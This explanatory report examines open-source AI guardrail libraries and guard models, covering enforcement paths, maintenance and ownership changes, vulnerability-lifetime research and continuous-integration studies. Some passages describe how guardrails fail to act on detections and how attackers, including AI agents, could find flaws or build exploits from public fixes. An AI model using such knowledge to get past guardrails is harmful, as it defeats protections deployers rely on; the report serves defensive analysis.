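# How the Engineering Quality of Open-Source AI Guardrail Projects Affects the Protection They Give

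## What an AI guardrail library does and where it can fail

An AI guardrail library is software that inspects the inputs and outputs of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, and can block, edit or flag them. A company might use one to keep its support chatbot from repeating a customer's home address, or to catch a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in text the model will read. Several of the best-known libraries are open source, which means anyone may read, copy and change the code. An organisation that builds one into its own product (a deployer) usually pays nothing for it and usually has no contract obliging anyone to fix it.

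A guardrail's detector determines whether content breaks a rule. Its enforcement path is the code that sends content to the detector and acts on the result. Improving the detector takes data and training, but maintainers also have to test and repair the enforcement path, so the protection a guardrail gives depends on ordinary software engineering as well as machine learning.

### The path of one request

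Suppose a bank runs its support chatbot behind NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from NVIDIA, and a customer types a question that includes her email address. The bank's application calls the library instead of sending her message straight to the model. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains that the library checks the request before it reaches the model and checks the answer before it reaches the customer.

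In that one call, the library first extracts the content to be checked. The request may hold much more than the typed message, such as earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents, images, or the arguments of a tool call (a request by the model to run another program, such as a database search). The library passes the content to one or more detectors, and each returns either a yes or no or a score that the library compares with a threshold. The library then acts on the results. According to NVIDIA, an input check, which the company calls a rail, can reject the message and stop further processing, or it can alter the message, for example by masking the email address. Once the model has answered, output rails can reject or alter the answer in the same way. Other rails cover the flow of the dialogue, retrieved documents and tool calls. The deployer chooses the rails in a configuration.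 If the configuration has none, the library forwards each request to the model without checking it.

Other libraries leave more of the last step, acting on a check's result, to the deployer. With Guardrails AI, a Python framework, the deployer combines small checks called validators into a guard and sets what happens when each one fails. The package's download page, *guardrails-ai*, shows a phone number validator that accepts 123-456-7890 but raises an exception for 1234-789-0000, an error signal that the calling program has to catch. LLM Guard, a third toolkit, returns a cleaned-up prompt and a flag for whether the prompt is valid. The deployer's own code decides what to do with the flag, according to *LLM Guard Is Archived* by Ben (no surname given), who writes for Grepture, a company that sells a competing product. If that code never reads the flag, LLM Guard can detect a bad prompt but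 nothing blocks it.

### Libraries, guard models and gateways

People use the word "guardrail" for rather different kinds of software. NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI and LLM Guard are libraries or toolkits that supply the enforcement path and a choice of detectors. LLM Guard has 15 input scanners and 20 output scanners, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*. For NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library* lists checks that prompt a language model to judge the text, community models, and free or paid third-party services. A deployer who installs NeMo Guardrails may therefore depend on companies whose code is not in the library.

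Llama Guard, from Meta, and Granite Guardian, from IBM, are guard models, which are models trained to serve as detectors. In a 2024 survey for the industry group AI Alliance, Spisak, Greco and colleagues described Llama Guard as a series of models for moderating both inputs and outputs, including image inputs in the latest versions, and Granite Guardian as a detector of the risks catalogued in IBM's AI Risk Atlas. A guard model only produces a verdict, so another program has to pass it the input and act on the verdict. Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail* distinguishes between small classifiers tuned to separate safe and unsafe text and larger generative models prompted to act as judges. It also reports that most guard models have their own routines for preparing the input and reading the output, so switching models usually means changing the code that enforces the verdict too.

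A gateway sits on the network between applications and the companies that serve the models, and can run guardrails on whatever passes through. BerriAI's *litellm 1.110.4* (2026) describes LiteLLM, one such gateway, as a single interface to more than 100 model providers. A deployer can run it as a server or load it as a library. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026), a study of repairs to AI safety code, includes faults in the guardrails of LiteLLM's proxy.

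Ben, whose employer sells gateways, argues that they give better coverage than libraries. He observes that a library runs only where a programmer has called it, so each new background job or agent is another place where the check can be missed, whereas a gateway scans all outgoing traffic. His point about libraries is convincing without data, despite his employer's interest. His point about gateways holds only if all outgoing traffic has to pass through the gateway, and even then the gateway must extract the right content and act on the result, as a library must.

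The categories also overlap. People deploying Red Hat's OpenShift AI can attach NeMo Guardrails to a gateway to check agents' tool calls, according to the company's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*. OpenGuardrails, an open project led by a company of the same name, combines a guard model with a platform that runs either as a gateway or as a service the application calls.

### Who maintains them

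In open-source software, a maintainer is a person who has the right to accept changes to a project and publish its releases. A release is a numbered version that the maintainers publish for others to install. A dependency is another package that a piece of software needs to run. Continuous integration (CI) means automatically building and testing a project each time its code changes. A fork is an independent copy of a project that other people maintain, and the original is then called the upstream project. A CVE is a numbered entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. For example, *CVE-2026-45758* is the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for a malicious release of the Guardrails AI package.

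A company backs each of the seven projects above, though not always the company that started it. NVIDIA actively develops NeMo Guardrails. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails*, a copy of the project's release notes, lists six releases between October 2025 and May 2026, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* have since reached version 0.24.1. NVIDIA also invites and receives outside contributions. The notes for the March 2026 release list five first-time contributors. Judging by their user names, one works for the security firm Trend Micro and another for the monitoring firm Fiddler, and each updated the connection with their employer's product. A list of new contributors doesn't show who writes most of the code, but this one fits a common pattern in which the team behind a "community-maintained" project consists of one company's staff and occasional contributors, some of whom have a product to connect.

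An open-source project run by a company depends on that company's priorities. Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms, bought Guardrails AI in September 2026. In its announcement, Harvey (2026) reported that the framework had more than 250,000 downloads a month and said that the founders and their team would join its product and engineering organisation and start on its projects immediately. It did not name anyone to maintain the open-source framework. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* that Harvey was putting its new money into its own models and the engineers to build them. Harvey may well keep some of the team on the public code, but deployers cannot count on it.

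Protect AI, the company that owned LLM Guard, became part of Palo Alto Networks, which archived the code in July 2026, making it read-only. The PyPI package *llm-guardrails-maintained*, which appears to be a fork, offers bug fixes and support for newer versions of Python.

BerriAI runs LiteLLM and published a release as recently as 25 November 2026. Meta and IBM train their guard models themselves. Outsiders can adjust a copy for their own use, but they cannot submit a small correction to the original as they can with code.

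### Protection as a product of four conditions

A guardrail stops a harmful message only if four things all happen. The application must call the guardrail, the content must reach the detector, the detector must recognise it, and the enforcement path must act on the verdict. The share of harmful messages stopped is then a product:

share stopped = P(called) × P(reaches the detector) × P(recognised) × P(acted on)

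The figures below are invented, to show how the arithmetic behaves.

| Invented case | Called | Reaches detector | Recognised | Acted on | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything connected | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| One route with 20% of traffic loses its verdicts | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Same fault, better detector | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Same fault, perfect detector | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

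In the second row, the detector works as well as before, but a fifth of its verdicts are never acted on, and protection falls by 17 percentage points. Reconnecting the one broken route restores all of them. Halving the detector's misses, which could take months of work on data and training, recovers about four points, and even a flawless detector would leave protection well below its original level.

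If the detector instead recognised only half of the harmful content and the rest of the chain worked nearly perfectly, almost all the possible gain would come from improving the detector. The model therefore does not show that engineering matters more than detection. A deployer needs all four figures to decide where to focus effort, and a detection benchmark score provides only one of them.

Faults like the one in the table occur in real libraries. Liao tests separately whether a detector picks up content and whether the intended action follows, because the two fail in different places. In one case from NeMo Guardrails, a pattern detector correctly reported a match, but the library let the output through because no code turned the match into a decision to block.

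Multiplying the four figures assumes that they are independent. The product would be exact if each figure were a probability conditional on the earlier steps, so that the detector's rate, for example, was measured only on content that had reached it. In practice, a deployer would take the detector's rate from a benchmark and estimate the other figures from code reviews or logs, and the failures may well be correlated. Attackers look for the weak route, and if 60% of the harmful messages arrived over the broken route rather than 20%, the share stopped would drop from 0.67 to 0.34. Correlation can also raise the share stopped. If the 2% of messages lost on the way to the detector were all ones that it would have missed anyway, the first row would come to about 0.855 instead of 0.838. The product is therefore much more useful for locating a weakness than for predicting how safe a particular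 deployment is.

It also leaves out false alarms. A deployer can raise the third figure by lowering the detector's threshold, but this also blocks more harmless messages, and the right setting varies widely. Help Net Security's *OpenGuardrails* quotes that project's chief executive on two customers: a mental-health service for young people that needs very high sensitivity to talk of self-harm, and a complaints desk that flags only the most severe insults. The same detector would have a different recognition rate in each setting.

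### Two ways of ageing

Guardrail software can get worse even when nobody changes it. One way this happens is that code stops working when the software or services it depends on change. Some Guardrails AI validators ran their models on servers that the company hosted. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0* said those servers would shut down on 6 August 2026 and told deployers to run the models themselves or supply their own server. The guide also described changes to how deployers install validators and how their programs load them.

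NeMo Guardrails has regularly needed such adjustments. An earlier version removed support for a model service that had closed on 5 February 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. In January 2026 the maintainers fixed part of the library to work with a new version of LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, and by May they had made LangChain optional. Version 0.24.1 included a fix so that the library's content-safety checks could read the responses of NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3.5, which shows that a new model can break the code around it by answering in a different format.

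A guardrail can also age while its code still runs perfectly, because its detector misses new kinds of content. Ben gives the example of a scanner for leaked passwords and access keys, which will miss a provider's new key format if its list of patterns is frozen. This is almost true by definition for fixed patterns. Ben argues that trained detectors of prompt injection also become less effective, because attack techniques evolve and an abandoned model never gets retrained. That is plausible, but Ben offers no measurements of the decline, and only testing can show how fast it happens. Mozilla.ai mentions that the text in a live product may also differ from the guard model's training data, a related problem that can exist from the first day.

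The distinction matters for upkeep because the warning signs differ. A changed dependency often produces an error, and CI can catch it before a release if the tests exercise the affected code. Whether users stay protected until the problem is fixed depends on whether the software blocks a request or lets it through unchecked when a detector fails to return a result. An outdated detector produces no error. It keeps returning verdicts, and its old tests keep passing until somebody adds examples of the new content.

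## Repository histories: how long security flaws stay in code

A security flaw in a guardrail's code, like an outdated detector, can show no visible sign, so nobody has a reason to look for it. To learn how long such flaws usually last, researchers read the version histories of open-source projects. Most projects keep theirs in git, which stores each change as a dated commit. A flaw's vulnerability lifetime is the time between the commit that introduced it and the commit that fixed it. Users remain exposed after that until the maintainers publish a release with the fix and the users install it.

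Nearly all of this work concerns large, old C and C++ programs such as the Linux kernel, whereas the main guardrail libraries first appeared around 2023 and mostly use Python. Repository histories are still the best evidence on how slowly people find flaws in public code, though some of the most striking figures depend heavily on how the researchers counted.

### Tracing a flaw to its origin

The date of the fix is usually easy to find, because the commit message may give the CVE number or the CVE entry may link to the commit. To find where the flaw came from, researchers take the lines that the fix changed and use the command git blame to find the commit that last touched each line before the fix. If the fix replaced one bad line, the commit that wrote that line probably introduced the flaw.

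Git blame often has no faulty line to date, because many fixes add a check that somebody forgot. The NeMo Guardrails fault in which no code turned a match into a block would pose this problem. A flaw can also have several origins. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, describe a Linux Bluetooth flaw that came from five commits over eight years. In another case, a developer accidentally removed a flaw while tidying the code, and it came back six months later with a new feature. They measure a flaw's lifetime from the first commit that contributed to it to the last one that fixed it.

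To measure the error in automatic tracing, Alexopoulos and colleagues collected 1,171 CVEs whose origins maintainers or researchers had already traced by hand. The average lifetime of these flaws was 1,248 days. An older method, from Li and Paxson, uses the most recent commit that git blame returns, and underestimated that average by 347 days. Alexopoulos and colleagues instead average the dates of all the commits returned, weighting each by the number of times it appears. If three blamed lines date from January 2018 and one from January 2022, the estimate is January 2019. They also run git blame on the lines around newly added code, which gives an approximate date for a flaw caused by a missing check. Their method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days.

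The estimate is nearly useless for a single flaw because the errors have a standard deviation of more than 900 days, but they largely cancel out in an average over many flaws. The 95% margin is about 176 days either way with 100 flaws and 395 days with 20, which is the largest margin Alexopoulos and colleagues would accept. By the same arithmetic, a guardrail library with five known CVEs would have a margin of more than two years.

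### Lifetimes in eleven large projects

Alexopoulos and colleagues then applied the method to 5,914 CVEs from 11 projects in C and C++. The flaws stayed in the code for an average of 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was about three years. The average varied widely by project. It was 2.1 years for Chromium (the code base behind Google's Chrome browser), 4.7 years for Linux, and 7.1 years for OpenSSL, an encryption library that its developers overhauled after the Heartbleed flaw of 2014.

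These averages don't rank the projects by engineering quality, because flaw lifetimes closely follow the overall age of a project's code. A project that rewrites its code often may have young flaws simply because its code is young. Alexopoulos and colleagues propose comparing the average lifetime of flaws with the average age of all the code. In the four projects where they did this, flaws were younger than the code around them, which suggests that looking for flaws does some good.

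The sample also favours projects that many people examine, because each one needed at least 100 CVEs and records good enough to match CVEs to fixes. A little-used library might have only three CVEs because almost nobody has looked for flaws in it, and the study does not show how long flaws last in code like that.

A fuzzer is a program that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzers became common in open-source work around 2016, and they are especially good at exposing memory flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetimes of memory flaws in Linux followed the same trend as those of other flaws between 2011 and 2020. They had expected the average lifetime of memory flaws to rise at first, as fuzzers found old ones, and then to drop, but they saw neither change.

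Part of the reason may be that fuzzing a complex system is never finished. One researcher reported a batch of flaws in Linux's USB code in 2017 and another batch in the same code in 2019. The result also covers only flaws with a CVE. The kernel fuzzer syzkaller had led to fixes for more than 3,000 Linux bugs, but most of them never got a CVE. So fuzzers may have done a lot of good that CVE lifetimes don't measure.

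### What a three-year-old project can show

The lifetimes in the study roughly follow an exponential distribution. This means that people find the same fraction of the remaining flaws each year, however old those flaws are. If the mean lifetime is μ years, the share of eventually found flaws that remains after t years is

share remaining = e^(−t/μ)

Suppose a project also adds λ new flaws a year at a steady rate. Of the flaws it added s years ago, a share e^(−s/μ) is still there. Adding these up from s = 0 to the project's present age t gives the number of latent flaws, those present in the code that nobody has yet fixed:

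latent flaws = λμ(1 − e^(−t/μ))

If a project adds five security flaws a year and each lasts four years on average, then after three years it has about 10.6 latent flaws out of the 15 it has added. The rate of five a year is invented, because nobody knows the true rate for any guardrail library. The table combines this rate with mean lifetimes close to those of Chromium, the whole sample and OpenSSL.

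| True mean lifetime | Share of flaws left 3 years after introduction | Latent flaws when the project is 3 years old | Fixed by then | Mean lifetime of the fixed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 22% | 7.8 | 7.2 | 0.78 years |
| 4 years | 47% | 10.6 | 4.4 | 0.88 years |
| 7 years | 65% | 12.2 | 2.8 | 0.93 years |

The right-hand column shows what a researcher would measure from the repository today. All three projects seem to fix their flaws in less than a year, although the true means range from two to seven years. A flaw that takes five years to find cannot appear in a three-year history, and one that takes two and a half years appears only if it was introduced in the first six months. Statisticians call this right-censoring, meaning that observation stops before the slow cases finish. The measured figures also differ by less than two months, which is far too little to tell the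 projects apart with a handful of CVEs.

The number of fixes doesn't show how many flaws remain either, because it also depends on λ. A project that added 13 flaws a year with a seven-year mean would also have fixed about seven by now, like the project in the top row, but it would have about 32 latent flaws instead of eight. So neither a short CVE list nor a record of quick fixes is good evidence that a young guardrail library is nearly free of flaws.

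Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of the flaws fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days a year, and the same model explains part of this rise. If the true mean lifetime is a constant four years, the flaws a project fixes when it is three years old have an average lifetime of 1.3 years, rising to 3.1 years when the project is ten and 3.9 years when it is twenty. Guardrail projects will probably report older and older flaws over the next decade even if their maintainers work as well as they do now.

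The exponential curve is only an approximation, though it fitted the study's data well up to about 5,000 days. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) analysed 90,760 fixes of all kinds of bugs and found a longer tail. From about 200 days after a kernel release, the cumulative number of fixes grew roughly as the cube root of elapsed time, so fixes kept arriving for years at a slowly falling rate. If guardrail flaws behave like that, the exponential model underestimates how many last for many years.

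### Are developers finding Linux bugs faster?

Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used a much larger data set of 125,183 Linux bug fixes. Kernel developers often add a "Fixes:" tag to a repair, naming the commit that introduced the bug, so she did not need git blame. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median 0.7, and 13.5% of the bugs lasted five years or more. Only 158 of the records carry a CVE number, so most are ordinary bugs, and her figures do not contradict the 4.7 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for Linux security flaws.

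Qu also reports that developers found none of the bugs introduced in 2010 within a year, but 69% of those introduced in 2022, and she calls this real progress. She recognises that right-censoring makes the average lifetimes of recent bugs look too short, so she offers the share found within a year as a fairer comparison.

The 0% starting point results from how fixes were recorded. *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history* (Corbet, 2022) reports that the tag first appeared in its present form in October 2013, for kernel version 3.12. LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release*, the data behind that article, shows no tagged fixes in any earlier version. A developer who fixed a 2010 bug in 2011 had no such tag to use, so the bug is missing from Qu's data. The data could include only those 2010 bugs that survived for almost three years, so the share found within one year had to be zero.

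Use of the tag then spread gradually. Keller (2014) explained it to contributors in *Documentation/SubmittingPatches*, and by version 4.20 almost 12.5% of all kernel commits carried it (Smackerel of Opinion, 2019). Many quick repairs of bugs from 2014 must therefore be missing too.

Right-censoring distorts the later years, even in Qu's fairer comparison. Her percentages are shares of the bugs found so far, and by January 2026 developers had spent about seven and a half years finding bugs introduced in 2018 but only three and a half finding those from 2022, so the 2022 total is still missing the bugs that take longer to find. The curve from Shape of Code gives a rough estimate of this effect. In that curve, cumulative fixes grow as time to the power 0.34, so the share found in the first year, out of all those found in T years, is (1/T)^0.34. The right-hand column below assumes that this curve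 never changed.

| Year the bug arrived | Found within a year, according to Qu | Expected with no change in discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0% | 39% |
| 2014 | 31% | 44% |
| 2018 | 54% | 50% |
| 2022 | 69% | 65% |

From 2018 to 2022 the share rises by 15 points in both columns. The levels aren't strictly comparable, because Shape of Code counts from the kernel's release and Qu from the commit, but censoring alone could produce the entire rise. The larger gaps in 2010 and 2014 are consistent with missing tags. Developers may still have become faster, but testing this would require leaving out the years before the tag was common and following each year's bugs for the same length of time.

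Corbet's counts of kernel bugs show how censoring misleads. His 2022 count suggested that, since around version 5.0, developers had been fixing more bugs than they introduced, though he warned that the recent figures were too low. When he repeated the count in *Development statistics for 6.17* (Corbet, 2025), the crossover had moved to version 5.8, because developers had had three more years to find the bugs in the versions between.

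Qu attributes much of the faster discovery to syzkaller and related tools, whereas Alexopoulos and colleagues saw no effect of fuzzing in the same kernel. Both could be partly right if fuzzers catch many ordinary bugs soon after they arrive while the flaws that receive CVEs last as long as ever. Qu's more persuasive evidence is that bugs last 1.4 years on average in the kernel's graphics code, which has its own fuzzing systems, and 4.2 years in its drivers for CAN, a type of network common in cars. But far more people also use and work on the graphics code, and Qu grants that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. Teams also keep records differently. A kernel developer commenting on Corbet's 2025 article noted that many teams now fold a quick repair into the original commit, which leaves no tagged fix to count.

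### Whether code gets safer with age

If flaws take years to surface, deployers might reasonably prefer old code to new, but researchers once disagreed about whether that helps. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla argued that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. If the rate was constant, years of patching would have left about as many flaws as before.

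In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced 140 vulnerabilities over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They found that 87 were already in the first release studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. The decline was slow, and the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Exponential models did not fit the data, and the one model that did implied that about a third of the old flaws were still in the code at the end of the period.

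In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. The number of vulnerabilities per line of code fell in both, but the code added in each new release did not become reliably safer. The improvement was mainly in old code that stayed in place while people repaired it. OpenBSD had plenty of such code, since 61% of its lines had not changed in seven and a half years.

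Reports can also fall because fewer people are looking for flaws, and Ozment and Schechter could not measure that effort. Even if their result is accurate, it offers users of guardrail libraries limited reassurance, because these libraries have to keep changing as models and frameworks change. Each rewrite of the code that reads a model's response adds lines with no history of repair. An archived project's code no longer changes, but nobody can merge a fix either.

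### From a private report to a public warning

A flaw's lifetime ends when a fix enters the repository, but deployers often learn of the flaw only when somebody publishes a CVE. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which at least a year passed between the first trace of a flaw on GitHub and its entry in the NVD. Among the 94 cases they examined closely, the median time to a patch was nine days, but the median time to public disclosure was 619 days.

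The researchers chose the cases behind the 619-day figure because they were unusually slow. Such cases made up 15% of the 20,951 CVEs in the larger data set, and for three quarters of those CVEs the gap was 150 days or less. In 65 of the 94 cases, the maintainers had fixed the flaw but the public entry came late, usually with no recorded explanation. In 27, the maintainers had given the report low priority or doubted that it was a security problem, and in 16 the project was inactive. Some delays had more than one cause.

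One of the low-priority cases involved Glances, a system-monitoring tool written in Python, like most guardrail libraries. The maintainers acknowledged a flaw reported in February 2017 and scheduled a fix, but postponed it from one planned release to the next until July 2021, while regular work on the tool continued. Commit activity alone would have made the project look healthy. Sridharkumar and colleagues also cite a study by Alfadel and colleagues of 1,396 vulnerability reports in Python packages. Maintainers fixed about 41% of those flaws only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months from the first report.

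Late disclosure most harms deployers who upgrade only when a security scanner warns them. If the maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, the scanner has no advisory to match, and the deployer may keep the old version for years. Meanwhile, anyone who reads the repository, including attackers, can see the fix.

### What carries over to Python guardrails

Python manages memory automatically, so guardrail code in pure Python avoids most of the memory errors common in C, though it may depend on packages that contain C code. This should reduce the number of flaws, λ, but may not change their lifetimes much. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. Qu did find a difference, using far more Linux bugs but a cruder method of sorting them. Race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap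 in a particular way, lasted 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for a common kind of memory error. Guardrails that check many requests at once can also have race conditions.

Studies of other languages report lifetimes of a similar order. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports averages of 847 to 1,473 days, depending on the package ecosystem, measured from the first vulnerable release to the first fixed one. For JavaScript projects, *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites an average of 511 days from a 2021 study by Bandara and colleagues, who also found that some fixes had introduced new vulnerabilities in 90% of the projects. These averages differ partly because studies define "lifetime" differently. In *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), for instance, it means the period in which a possibly unfixed flaw is publicly visible, which excludes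 the time before anyone noticed the flaw. None of these studies supports an exact figure for guardrails, but together they make a lifetime of a year or more a sensible default assumption.

Some features of guardrails could make their flaws harder to find than those in C programs. A memory error often crashes the program, and a fuzzer can detect a crash without a description of what the program is meant to do. A guardrail that lets a harmful message through doesn't crash, so a fuzzer can detect the failure only if someone has written a test that says the message should be stopped. Maintainers may also file the fault as an ordinary bug with no CVE, which leaves it out of studies that count CVEs. On the other hand, a guardrail library is tiny compared with the Linux kernel, so one person can realistically read the whole enforcement path.

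Flaws may also last longer when the people reading the code did not write it. Qu (2026), in *Who Writes the Bugs?*, found that kernel bugs lasted 0.88 years on average when their own author fixed them and 2.59 years when somebody else did. She concludes that long-term ownership of code shortens bug lifetimes. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because authors tend to catch their own mistakes in the first weeks and cannot fix anything after they leave. Still, a newcomer has to work out what the code was meant to do before noticing that it does something else. That is a reason for concern about Guardrails AI, whose founders and team have moved to Harvey's own projects.

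### How AI changes the search

These histories mostly describe people searching for flaws with the help of fuzzers. AI agents can now read an entire code base, report suspected flaws and test whether they are real. In the exponential model, the rates of independent searches add up. If people alone would take four years on average to find a flaw and AI agents alone would take one, the combined rate is 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 a year, and the mean time to find a flaw falls to 0.8 years. With five new flaws a year, the number of latent flaws would eventually settle at four instead of 20. These numbers are invented too, and the calculation is valid only if maintainers fix whatever the agents find.

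The change would be abrupt for maintainers. In the three-year-old project with 10.6 latent flaws, between two and three would normally be found each year. An agent that found half of them in one scan would give maintainers two years' worth of reports in a day, on top of any mistaken AI-written reports they already have to sort through. The average lifetime of fixed flaws would jump as old ones were found and fall only later, so for a while a long list of old flaws could be a sign that a project is getting safer.

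Attackers can run the same agents. If defenders find flaws at rate d and attackers at rate a, attackers find a flaw first in a/(a + d) of cases. Making both sides ten times faster does not change that fraction. The balance depends on who runs the search. A volunteer may never scan a small library, while an attacker who wants to get past one company's guardrail has a strong reason to scan it.

Tools can also look for flaws in new commits. Qu trained a model, VulnBERT, to predict whether a commit introduces a vulnerability. On kernel commits from 2024, it caught 92.2% of those that did and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the rest. The reported precision of 98.7% implies that about half of the test commits introduced vulnerabilities. In Qu's data, only about 9% of real commits do, and at that rate roughly 12% of the alarms would be false. The model is still useful for deciding which commits to review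 first. Qu notes that it cannot catch logic errors that don't show up in the form of the code. Many failures in an enforcement path are errors of this kind.

The more urgent change may be that maintainers have less time to patch. A public repository contains clues to a flaw long before its CVE appears, such as a user's complaint, a discussion between maintainers or the repair itself. Sridharkumar and colleagues tested whether existing detection tools could recognise slow-to-surface flaws from such clues. Together, the tools identified 1,059 of 2,402, or 44%. A new system, which uses a language model to summarise the clues, raised the coverage by 14% and reached 90% on the subset of cases suited to it. Coverage does not account for false alarms. They built the system to help defenders, but an attacker can read the same clues, and an AI agent can then write and test an exploit, a program that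 takes advantage of the flaw.

Suppose a fix for a guardrail becomes public on day 0 and a deployer installs it on day 44. An attacker who needs 30 days to turn the fix into a working exploit has 14 days to use it against the deployer, while an agent that needs one day has 43 days. Finding the flaw sooner does not shorten this period. The maintainers can shorten it by publishing a release with the fix immediately, and the deployer can shorten it by installing that release without waiting for a CVE.

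## Comparisons of projects: what continuous integration and testing change

A guardrail project that tests every change may have fewer flaws because of the tests, or it may have both good tests and few flaws because skilled people have enough time to work on it. A deployer can see the tests in the repository but can't easily see how skilled the team is or how much time it has, so it matters how much of the benefit comes from the tests themselves.

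Researchers have studied the effect of continuous integration (CI) by comparing projects with and without it, or the same projects before and after they adopted it. They couldn't assign CI to projects at random. They mostly had to measure quality by bug reports, which can rise because a project has more bugs or because people have become better at finding them. Their data end by 2022, before the main guardrail libraries appeared.

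### Bug reports before and after CI

*Quality and Productivity Outcomes Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub*, by Vasilescu, Yu and colleagues, compares the year before 246 projects adopted Travis CI, a hosted CI service, with the year after. It adjusts for each project's age, size, popularity and amount of test code. After adoption, the projects merged about 20% more changes from their core developers (in effect, their maintainers).

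Vasilescu and colleagues studied bugs in a smaller set of 42 projects that labelled their bug reports consistently. Core developers reported 48% more bugs a month once their project had continuous integration (CI), while the number reported by outside users did not change significantly. They conclude that CI helps developers find bugs and that users do not experience worse software.

The estimated change in user bug reports is imprecise because users filed slightly less than one per project per month. The estimate was an 18% rise, and the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 21% fewer reports to 76% more. CI could therefore have made the software noticeably better or worse for users without this study detecting it. The projects were also merging more changes, so a steady number of user reports might mean fewer bugs per change. The researchers also acknowledge that some projects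 may have adopted CI because they were attracting a lot of interest or because their developers already cared about quality.

A later study, *Characterizing The Influence of Continuous Integration* (Rahman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), found that open-source projects closed a larger share of reported bugs after adopting CI, but proprietary projects did not. It examined 150 open-source projects and 123 proprietary projects from one company, and calculated the share of reported bugs that each team closed each month. The median open-source project's average rose from 0.03 before CI to 0.15 after it. This difference was statistically significant, but the effect size of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, is small by the convention the study followed. The proprietary median was 0.04 before CI and 0.03 after it, and the difference was not significant.

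Rahman and colleagues suggest that the company's programmers committed code too rarely to get much feedback from CI. The median rate rose from 0.9 to 2.2 commits per programmer per month in the open-source projects but did not rise in the proprietary ones. The researchers also suggest that a few people do most of the work in many company projects, whatever tools those projects use. Both ideas are plausible, but the study didn't test either.

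The age of the projects could also explain part of the open-source gain. Every project in the study began in 2014 or later, so the months before CI were its first months. Open-source projects often gain contributors as they become better known, and more contributors can close more bugs with or without CI. A project that closes many bug reports may also still have many bugs.

### When a rise in bug reports is good news

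The number of bugs reported is the number of bugs in the code multiplied by the share that people find and report. The invented figures below show how reports can rise by the same amount whether the number of bugs in the code goes up or down.

| Invented case | Bugs in the code | Share found | Bugs reported | Bugs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before CI | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| After CI: fewer bugs, better detection | 16 | 75% | 12 | 4 |
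| After CI: more bugs, same detection | 24 | 50% | 12 | 12 |

Bug reports rise by 20% in both of the later cases. Users are left with four bugs instead of ten in one case, and twelve instead of ten in the other. Splitting the reports by who filed them, as Vasilescu and colleagues did, helps a little in telling these cases apart, because better testing should mostly increase reports from developers. But developers would also report more bugs if they were writing more faulty code.

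Researchers have interpreted similar numbers in opposite ways. Rahman and colleagues counted closed bugs as a benefit of CI, but Santos, da Costa and Kulesza (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Continuous Integration Practices on the Productivity and Quality*, took a high number of closed bug reports as a sign of lower quality.

To find out which habits matter among projects that already have CI, Santos and his co-authors measured five over two years in 90 active GitHub projects: how often each project built its code, how often its developers committed changes, how long builds took, how often builds failed, and how long they stayed broken. Projects that built more often had more bug reports, and the main part of their statistical model puts the number for a project that builds every day at about 2.7 times that for one that builds every other day. Projects with healthier builds had fewer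 bug reports, with about 31% fewer in a project whose builds never fail than in one with failures on half of all days.

Projects that took longer to repair broken builds also had fewer bug reports, which surprised Santos and colleagues. They suspect that slow repairs are typical of less active projects, which also receive few reports. The same reasoning casts doubt on the result for frequent builds, since more active projects build more often and have more people to report bugs, and the model of bug reports did not adjust for the number of users or developers. The link between healthy builds and fewer reports is a bit more convincing because the model did adjust for how often projects built and committed, but poorly structured code could still cause both broken builds and bugs.

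The researchers also read comments on about 90 proposed changes from each of two groups, without knowing which group a comment came from. One group was eight projects that did well on all five habits, and the other was eight that did badly on all five. Comments about failing tests appeared 13 times in the weak group and three times in the strong one, while signs of code review appeared twice in the weak group and ten times in the strong one. The samples are small, but they suggest that good habits tend to occur together, so it is hard to attribute a project's results to any one of them.

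### An attempt to find the cause

*Continuous Integration and Software Quality* (Soares, da Costa and Kulesza, 2023) tried to separate cause from correlation with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Data can contradict such a graph. For example, if a project's age affects commit frequency only by making CI more likely, then age and commit frequency should be unrelated among projects with the same CI status.

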